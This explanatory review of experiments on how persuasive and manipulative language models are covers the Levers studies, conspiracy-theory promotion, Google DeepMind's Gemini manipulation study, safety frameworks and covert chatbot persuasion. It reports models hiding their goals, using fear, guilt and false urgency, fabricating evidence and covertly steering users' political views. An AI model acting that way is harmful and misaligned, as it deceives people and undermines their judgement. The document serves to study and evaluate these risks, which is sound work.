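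Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with written texts in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with another version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing persuasive requests. Training it to imitate the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study raised the average attitude shift from 0.10 to 0.18 scale points. Training it further to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing.

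The data may explain both results. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may have needed to learn how to write an ordinary policy argument, so imitation helped it more. For the second step, Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments using individual readers' shifts in Anthropic's data. With so little information about each argument, the "better" one was often probably the one whose reader was easier to persuade. The experiment had 835 participants and was not preregistered. GPT-4's personalised arguments in the experiment also moved people no more than a neutral text did, which conflicts with most research on the subject.

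Personal data made models only slightly more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or trained the models and the reward model with details such as age and party affiliation. The average gain was 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Salvi and colleagues' earlier debates had too few participants to settle whether personal data helps, but the British sample in *Levers* was much larger.

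Prompts made more difference. Each model received one of eight prompts, and the most successful instructed it to present facts and evidence. Political campaigners have successfully used deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views before arguing) and moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's moral values), but as prompts both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. People may still use these techniques better than models do, since participants may not find a machine's sympathy convincing.

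Prompts that led models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Consistent with this, models lost their lead over expert debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues later limited them to human speed and message length.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data shifted opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among participants who had initially disagreed. The average combination shifted opinions by 9.4 points overall. A follow-up a month after the first experiment found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

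### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a model with web access check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but that share was lower in several of the conditions that made models more persuasive.

Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March version of GPT-4o also had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version. Choosing the most persuasive draft lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation, by contrast, raised accuracy but not persuasiveness.

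The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations produced 22.5 claims, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. But they also produced about 16 accurate claims, compared with about five in the average conversation, so it isn't clear that the false claims made them more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims, and use weaker material instead.

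To test whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could have detected only a very strong effect of lying. In a separate analysis that accounted for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false claims persuaded better.

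Anthropic's Deceptive prompt may have succeeded because it produced detailed evidence, whether true or false, although its success seems to suggest that falsehoods make a model more persuasive. There are also plenty of true arguments for and against a policy such as a higher minimum wage, so a model can argue either side without lying. Falsehoods should help more when the model is defending a false claim.

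### Ranking the companies' models

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on two US policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. They ran the second in November with 6,157 participants, keeping Grok 4 and replacing the others with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.

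In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement supporting the lower fees. The advertisement increased the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points over the control group, while conversation with the models increased it by 20.3 points on average. An advertisement for the minimum wage question failed to display, so Chen and colleagues took its effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

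These advertisements are a useful baseline because campaigns rely on them, but the conversations were also longer and interactive. The typical conversation included over 600 words from the chatbot and required the participant to reply, while the advertisements only required watching for under a minute. A human canvasser with the same amount of time might also be more persuasive than a short video. The result suggests that a campaign could gain more from each person who agrees to a conversation than from each person who watches an advertisement, but it doesn't show how many people would agree.

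Claude had the highest average in both experiments. Grok had the lowest in the second, and in the first its scores were close to those of GPT-4.1. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, though, and half used the same facts-and-evidence prompt as the British experiments. The results from November look different when separated by prompt:

| Model | Plain prompt (pp) | Facts-and-evidence prompt (pp) | Both prompts (pp) |
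|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 had the highest estimate with the plain prompt and the lowest with the facts-and-evidence prompt. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5. Claude's first place depends on giving the two prompts equal weight. When each model is given its better prompt, Claude and GPT-5 are practically tied at 20.3 and 20.4 points.

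Some of the gaps between models are also within the margin of error. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 16.7 points, GPT-5's was 14.5 and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. The 95% interval for the difference between any two of these models is about plus or minus 4 points, so Claude was clearly ahead of Grok but not of GPT-5.

To find out why the prompts worked differently, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. But a model may make such suggestions mainly to people who already seem to agree, in which case they would be a sign of successful persuasion rather than its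 cause. Only an experiment that randomly assigned calls to action could settle this.

### Arguing for something false

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether persuasion depends on the truth, because most have little accurate evidence in their favour. GPT-4o's effect when promoting them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6 once it had to be accurate. Other results from Costello and colleagues help explain this drop.

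Ordinary safety training did little to prevent persuasion. A version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, not significantly more than the standard version did. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant in the standard group began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour and ended at 99%. GPT-4o then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%. On average, such corrections reduced belief to below its starting level.

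The instruction to be accurate had two effects. In about 15% of conversations the model no longer promoted the theory, often arguing against it instead, and belief there fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the remaining conversations:

0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

The effect therefore fell from 11.9 points to 7.8 because the model's arguments became less persuasive, and from 7.8 to 4.6 because the model sometimes didn't make them. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this calculation less persuasive arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop.

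With the instruction, the share of clearly false claims in the model's arguments for theories that were mostly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but the model could still increase belief in those theories. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice called paltering, which fact-checking each sentence separately would mostly miss.

The final experiment, with 1,272 participants, compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when Costello and colleagues told the models to promote a theory.

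| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

Among the three models that usually argued for the theories as instructed, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the British finding that making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so participants believed them less afterward.

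Participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody in the experiment had to post anything.

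### Testing only the default model

A company that tests its model as released, with one ordinary prompt, learns roughly what an unskilled user could achieve with it. A skilled user could do better by trying several prompts or choosing among drafts, and anyone can retrain an open model. Collecting 56,283 conversations for a reward model is expensive, but *Levers* used its reward model to improve models from several companies, so a campaign would have to pay for the data only once.

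In a default test, unwillingness to persuade can also look like inability. GPT-5.2's score of −14.0 shows that it usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, but not how persuasive it would be if someone got around its refusals. OpenAI previously also tested versions without safety training, which was a sensible way to address this problem.

These results go out of date quickly. By the time of Chen and colleagues' November 2025 experiment, three of the four models in their August experiment had newer replacements. The November experiment was too early to include Claude Opus 4.5, which was released later that month, and their paper appeared in March 2026. In October 2026, Linch wrote that it was hard to know how persuasive AI systems had been even three months earlier. Models can also change without being renamed, as GPT-4o did when it became considerably more persuasive between August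 2024 and March 2025.

Findings about how to make models persuasive may not last longer than scores for individual models. The facts-and-evidence prompt was the best of eight in experiments that ended in May 2025, but it had no overall advantage in August and roughly halved GPT-5's effect in November. Chen and colleagues used different issues and American participants, so newer models may not be the only reason for the change. A company that relied on the earlier result and tested GPT-5 with only that prompt would have measured an 11-point effect and missed a 20-point one.

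## Google DeepMind's 2026 study of manipulation with 10,101 participants

A chatbot can change a person's mind by giving her good evidence or by frightening her, and her attitude shift can be the same either way. Costello and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by checking facts, but fact-checking doesn't detect techniques such as making people feel guilty or hurrying them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to count such techniques, and to measure separately whether people change their beliefs and behaviour.

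### Fair and unfair influence

The study's definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Rational persuasion means being open about one's goal and offering facts and reasons that the other person can examine, so it works only if the evidence holds up under their scrutiny. Manipulation means deliberately avoiding or weakening that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

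Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Trying to subvert a person's judgement wrongs her whether or not it succeeds, which the researchers call process harm. If the attempt succeeds and her new belief or action is bad for her, there is also outcome harm. A doctor who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to make a patient quit causes process harm, although the outcome is good. A chatbot that tries and fails to scare someone off a useful medicine also causes only process harm.

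Each kind of harm has its own measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with the model.

### Invented funds, charities and supplements

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November 2025. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Of the 10,101 participants, 2,762 lived in India and the rest were split fairly evenly between the other two countries. Most earlier experiments had covered political questions in Western countries and recorded beliefs but not actions.

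All participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning more:

- **Manipulation prompt:** participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had instructions to win them over to one side, without revealing this goal, and to use specific manipulative techniques.
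- **Goal-only prompt:** participants chatted with Gemini in the same way, and it again had a hidden goal. Its instructions didn't tell it to use manipulative techniques, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Cards:** participants turned over six information cards on the screen and talked to nobody. The cards also favoured one side.

In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether to end a tax break for private schools (UK), stop federal funding of public broadcasters (US), or replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment (India). Afterwards they could sign a petition that matched their final opinion and donate part of a bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group.

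In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in Britain, between a fund of large, established companies and a riskier fund of new technology companies. They could then ask to see a professional adviser about applying the strategy to their own money. They could also stake an extra bonus on the strategy (£1 or $1 outside India), which could double it or lose them half.

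Participants in the health studies compared two food supplements for a problem they had chosen. One of the sleep tablets worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took more than an hour to work and had few side effects. After stating a final preference, participants could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up between 20% and 100% of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

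The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, so participants could not have known about them beforehand and could not lose real savings or take a real pill. The researchers also did not let participants leave the browser window, to keep them from looking up the campaign groups.

The study therefore deceived its participants. A Google DeepMind ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood the explanation. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing serious harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small stakes as an indicator of larger risks. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's summary of the study, that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily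 predict behaviour outside it.

### From counts to an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many participants passed a cut-off rather than averaging attitude shifts. Participants had "flipped" if they began on the opposite side from Gemini or the cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They had "strengthened" their belief if they began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

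The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, Gemini argued under the manipulation prompt against the initial preference of 502 people, of whom 327 flipped and 175 did not. The cards argued against the preference of 435, of whom 153 flipped and 282 did not. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 1.87 / 0.54 ≈ 3.44

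An odds ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini and the cards did equally well. To get a 95% confidence interval, one first calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

√(1/327 + 1/175 + 1/153 + 1/282) ≈ 0.137

The 95% confidence interval around 3.44 runs from 2.63 to 4.51, found by dividing and multiplying 3.44 by e^(1.96 × 0.137), or about 1.31, so Gemini's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

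Gemini flipped 65% of the people it argued against, while the cards flipped 35%, so Gemini's success rate was about 1.85 times as high. The figure of 3.44 is an odds ratio, which is much larger than the ratio of success rates when the outcome is common, as it is here.

The cut-offs also discard information about how far each opinion moved. Someone who moves from 51 to 49 counts as having flipped, while someone who moves from 95 to 55 does not, although her opinion changed far more. The results therefore can't be compared with the average shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

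### Results in policy, finance and health

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Outcome | Manipulation prompt | Goal-only prompt | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
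| Finance: strengthened preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped preference | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped preference | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

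On policy, Gemini changed more beliefs than the cards under either prompt and gained more signatures, but donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In finance, it did much better than the cards on both measures of belief, and more people staked their bonus, but the number who asked for an adviser was not significantly higher.

In the finance groups, 1,020 people read cards and about 1,145 were under each prompt. If the researchers assigned a third of participants to each group, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a hundred tries, so more people may have dropped out of the card group. Dropout can't explain the result, however. The cards opposed the preference of 435 people, compared with 502 for Gemini. If the cards had opposed the preference of 67 more people and all of them had switched, the cards' success rate would still be only 44%.

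Health was different. With the manipulation prompt, Gemini flipped significantly more preferences than the cards but strengthened no more of them. With the goal-only prompt, it strengthened fewer than the cards did:

(300 / 300) / (315 / 231) ≈ 0.73

Talking to an AI prompted to persuade people was thus slightly less effective than reading six cards. Under the goal-only prompt, participants rated Gemini's knowledge of this subject 2.8 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. They also found it more repetitive on this subject.

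Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The ban on misinformation in the goal-only prompt may have contributed to this behavior. Nothing had been written about these supplements, so a model that could not invent anything had little to add to the description. In finance, it could draw on general knowledge about investing.

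Gemini changed what people did less than what they believed. On policy topics, it flipped beliefs 14 to 18 percentage points more often than the cards did, but it raised petition signing by only 5 to 7 points more than the cards did, and donating by about 3. Some of the extra signatures probably came from the change in belief alone, because each petition matched the participant's final opinion. Moving more people to Gemini's side would therefore have gained that side signatures, even if they felt no more strongly than anyone else.

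Two of the behavioural measures are poor signs of harm. Someone who asks to see a financial or health adviser may be acting on what the chatbot told her, or she may doubt it and want a second opinion, which would protect her. Staking the bonus in finance was also a fairly good bet, since a staked pound is worth £1.25 on average if doubling and halving are equally likely. This may help explain why half of the participants who read cards also took the bet.

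Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice in policy and health, but fewer strengthened their beliefs.

The paper concludes that results on manipulation from one region may not apply to another. That may well be true, but these comparisons don't test it directly because they pool the conditions within each country. If people in one country are more willing to sign petitions in every condition, the pooled rates will differ even if Gemini has the same advantage over the cards everywhere. The policies and bonuses also differed between countries. A direct test would compare Gemini's odds ratios across countries.

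### Manipulative techniques and their success

To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, the researchers looked for eight techniques in its replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, sowing doubt about a person's own perception, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around them. Another language model read every reply in the policy conversations and labelled the techniques it found.

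The study found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies under the manipulation prompt and in 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others were the most common. So Gemini sometimes used these techniques even when it was only given a side to argue for.

Gemini used manipulative techniques in more than three times as many replies under the manipulation prompt as under the goal-only prompt, but it was hardly more successful. It flipped 49% of opposing beliefs about policy under the manipulation prompt and 46% under the goal-only prompt. The 95% interval for that difference is about −3 to 9 points, so the techniques may have helped somewhat, but success clearly didn't increase in proportion to their use.

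In health, by contrast, the manipulation prompt flipped 55% of opposing preferences and the goal-only prompt 41%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers counted techniques only in policy, so they can't tell whether the techniques produced the difference in health or whether Gemini was just more talkative when it wasn't banned from making things up. The finding that propensity doesn't predict efficacy therefore comes from policy, the one subject where the choice of prompt made no significant difference to any outcome.

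Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their beliefs more often in conversations that contained a given technique. Belief change was less common when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more common when it maligned others or sowed doubt about people or institutions. No technique was significantly associated with behaviour. But Gemini determined when to use each technique, and it may have appealed to fear or guilt mainly when a participant resisted. Those appeals would then be more common in conversations that failed to change beliefs, even if they helped a little. To find out which techniques work, researchers would have to assign them at random, one at a time.

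These results depend on how accurately a model labelled replies as manipulative. The researchers tested the labelling model on clear examples that outside professors had classified, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, it agreed with human labellers in only 57.3% of cases, and the labellers saw no manipulation in about 30% of the replies it had flagged. The harder set contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives because it came from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged. The model's accuracy on ordinary transcripts is probably between 57.3% and 94.8%.

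People also disagreed with one another on the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the labelling model, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's labels are better than a layperson's. That seems fair, but 0.15 is still very low and suggests that even specialists lack a shared view of where a vivid warning becomes an appeal to fear.

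These errors matter less for the gap between the prompts than for the link between techniques and success. The gap is large, and the labelling model doesn't seem to flag neutral text very often. It flagged 1.9% of Gemini's replies in simulated conversations where Gemini was instructed only to help a user decide. But random labelling mistakes would obscure any relationship between a technique and a change of belief, so one would expect a weak correlation even if the true relationship were moderately strong.

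### Cards as the standard of comparison

None of the nine studies included human persuaders. Gemini usually changed more minds than six cards did, but a person with the same goal and the same five exchanges might have done so too. Conversation was more persuasive than a static message in the *Levers* experiments, so some of Gemini's lead probably comes from using conversation instead of fixed text.

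The cards were also designed to persuade, and in the policy domain they were disguised as summaries of opinions from Google search results. A group that read nothing would presumably have changed less, so the odds ratios understate the total effect of talking with Gemini.

The cards were much more persuasive in some subjects than in others. The health cards imitated customer reviews, with headlines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", and strengthened 58% of the preferences they supported. The finance cards gave analysts' views for and against the funds and strengthened only 17%. This affects the paper's ranking of subjects, which is based on how Gemini compared with the cards. Gemini ranked as most effective in finance and least effective in health, with odds ratios for strengthened beliefs under the manipulation prompt of 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. But Gemini strengthened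 the beliefs of the smallest share of people in finance (49%) and the largest in health (59%).

The plain percentages aren't a reliable ranking either, because moving imaginary money between funds is a different task from rating a sleep tablet. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong health cards may explain part of the pattern. They also conclude more broadly that a test in one subject can't replace a test in another. The comparison between prompts gives this conclusion some support that doesn't depend on the cards, since the manipulation prompt flipped many more preferences than the goal-only prompt in health but not in policy or finance.

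Another problem is that efficacy can include changes of mind that participants made for good reasons, which is why the paper calls it "persuasive efficacy". Under the goal-only prompt, more than 90% of the policy replies contained none of the eight techniques, yet Gemini still clearly outperformed the cards. Much of its success must have come from ordinary argument. Efficacy also ignores whether the change was bad for the participant, so talking someone out of the risky fund counts the same as talking someone into it.

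However, the list of techniques leaves out a kind of unfairness that both prompts shared. The researchers define rational persuasion as having an open goal, and Gemini hid its goal throughout. Participants don't seem to have noticed. Those in policy and finance tended to agree that the chatbot had given a balanced and objective perspective (average ratings between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5) and that its main priority was helping them make the best decision (between 3.5 and 3.8). People who believe an adviser is neutral will probably examine its arguments less carefully. By the researchers' own definition, then, a reply with only true and relevant facts could still be part of a manipulative conversation, and the labelling model would not flag it.

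The study tested one model in single, short text conversations. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is working out how to ethically test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. The company has released the materials needed to repeat the experiments, so other researchers could add human persuaders or a group that reads nothing.

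### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind developed these tests partly to apply its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added such a level for harmful manipulation. A company representative told reporters that new evaluations with human participants would help track the risk, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

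The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings through its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

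Before the first public release of a new leading model, the company runs "early warning evaluations". It compares the results with an alert threshold, set below the critical level so that the warning comes in time. If a model passes the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. It may also raise the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from that level. The company can publicly release a model that reaches the critical level only after an internal body approves a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

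That case may take competitors into account. If another company's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This could matter a good deal for manipulation, because the leading companies' models have been fairly close in persuasiveness. Several models might reach a dangerous level around the same time, and each company could then cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

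The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's criteria rest on similar considerations, but Google kept manipulation as a category and asked for less stringent security. In April 2026, Google also introduced a lower tier for significant but not severe risks, which covers areas such as biological weapons but not yet manipulation.

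The definition contains no number, so applying it depends heavily on judgement. An odds ratio of 3.44 for preferences between two imaginary funds might count as a substantial change of belief. Getting from there to severe harm requires assumptions about who would misuse the model, how many people they could reach and what those people would lose, which an experiment with a £1 stake cannot supply.

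### The Gemini safety reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation or come near the alert threshold. The human experiment behind this conclusion was an early version of the larger study, with 610 British participants. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read cards.

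Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. The report found no significant difference between the two models, but with samples of this size, a moderate increase in the effectiveness of manipulation could easily have gone unnoticed. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the 95% interval for a difference in an outcome near 50% would extend about 7 percentage points either way. For flipped beliefs, it would extend about 10 points, because only about half of participants could have one.

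Gemini 3 Pro had a higher propensity to manipulate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often, even in simulated conversations where its only instructions were to help the user reach a decision. This didn't count towards the critical level because the framework focuses on outcomes, so the company relied mainly on efficacy. That choice is reasonable, since a model that manipulates ineffectively is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it also means that a model could become steadily more manipulative in its ordinary behaviour without reaching the critical level.

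The comparison with cards fits the framework's wording better than the study's broader aims. A world without AI would still have written material, but it would also have canvassers, salespeople and swindlers, and a campaign that couldn't use a chatbot might hire people instead. The harm AI adds would then depend on how much cheaper or more persuasive the model is than those people, which a comparison with cards can't measure.

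Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. This is hard to reconcile with *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which found that the same model complied with almost every request to argue for clearly harmful acts. The two tests used different prompts and defined failure differently, and a broad set of prompts may include few direct requests for persuasion.

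The company's reports have given more space to manipulation since then. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered it in about three pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 14 pages on it. Most of those pages assess the model against the critical level, and the report also includes independent outside testing.

### Outcomes and attempts in European rules

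Akbulut and colleagues explain that European rules also define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act for companies that build models such as Gemini, takes a similar approach. Under such a definition, a chatbot that tries to frighten users and fails has not necessarily done anything harmful.

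Akbulut and colleagues give several reasons for measuring lesser outcomes and attempts as well. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to measure it, and small harms to individuals may add up across a society. Before release, a company can also observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its eventual effects on the public.

The researchers also hoped that manipulation attempts might predict outcomes. A company could then estimate how much harm a new model would do by having a labelling model read transcripts, which is quick and cheap. The results give little support for this so far. In the policy conversations, the prompt that more than tripled the share of manipulative replies did not significantly increase changed beliefs, signatures or donations. For now, a company accountable for outcomes still needs to test its models on people.

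## How much people are persuaded outside assigned conversations

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers assigned participants to read an argument or talk with a model, and paid them to do it. In ordinary life, people can ignore a political message, close the window or never raise the subject. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. A person has to receive a message before she can accept it, and most experiments measure acceptance after guaranteeing that everyone receives the message.

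The average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 20 percentage points but only one person in a hundred has the conversation, support across the population rises by 0.2 points.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 people. They compared two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 with a three-minute video of a teacher and 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. The models were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for lower in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

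The team then estimated the cost of gaining one lasting supporter. For the chatbot, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with it, first without payment and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
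| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody has to pay attention. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the lowest, which cut the advertisement's effect from 5 points to 0.05. They did not discount the chatbot's effect in the same way, although they noticed that people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta.

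With the median answer, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter about $7. At any figure above roughly 2%, the advertisement costs less per persuaded voter than the cheapest chatbot. The discount should probably be smaller for a conversation someone chooses to have than for a video they are waiting to get past, but the estimate is too sensitive to this assumption to settle which method costs less.

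The recruitment figures are more informative. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or 0.9%. Even if each conversation had its full 5-point effect, the average over everyone who saw the invitation would be

0.9% × 5 ≈ 0.04 points

which is close to the 0.05 points that the team assumed for a YouTube advertisement. Prolific users are easier to recruit, but the site has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

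### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone, because people already come to it with questions. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such a chatbot could shift its users' opinions without telling them. Kalla, who also worked on the cost estimate, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups in a preregistered field experiment:

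- **Covert persuasion:** a custom-built chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- **Ordinary chatbot:** participants used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion:** participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

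The covert effect may well be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the 95% interval for a difference between two of them would extend about 0.09 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The upper end of the interval for the covert effect would then be about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would narrow the interval.

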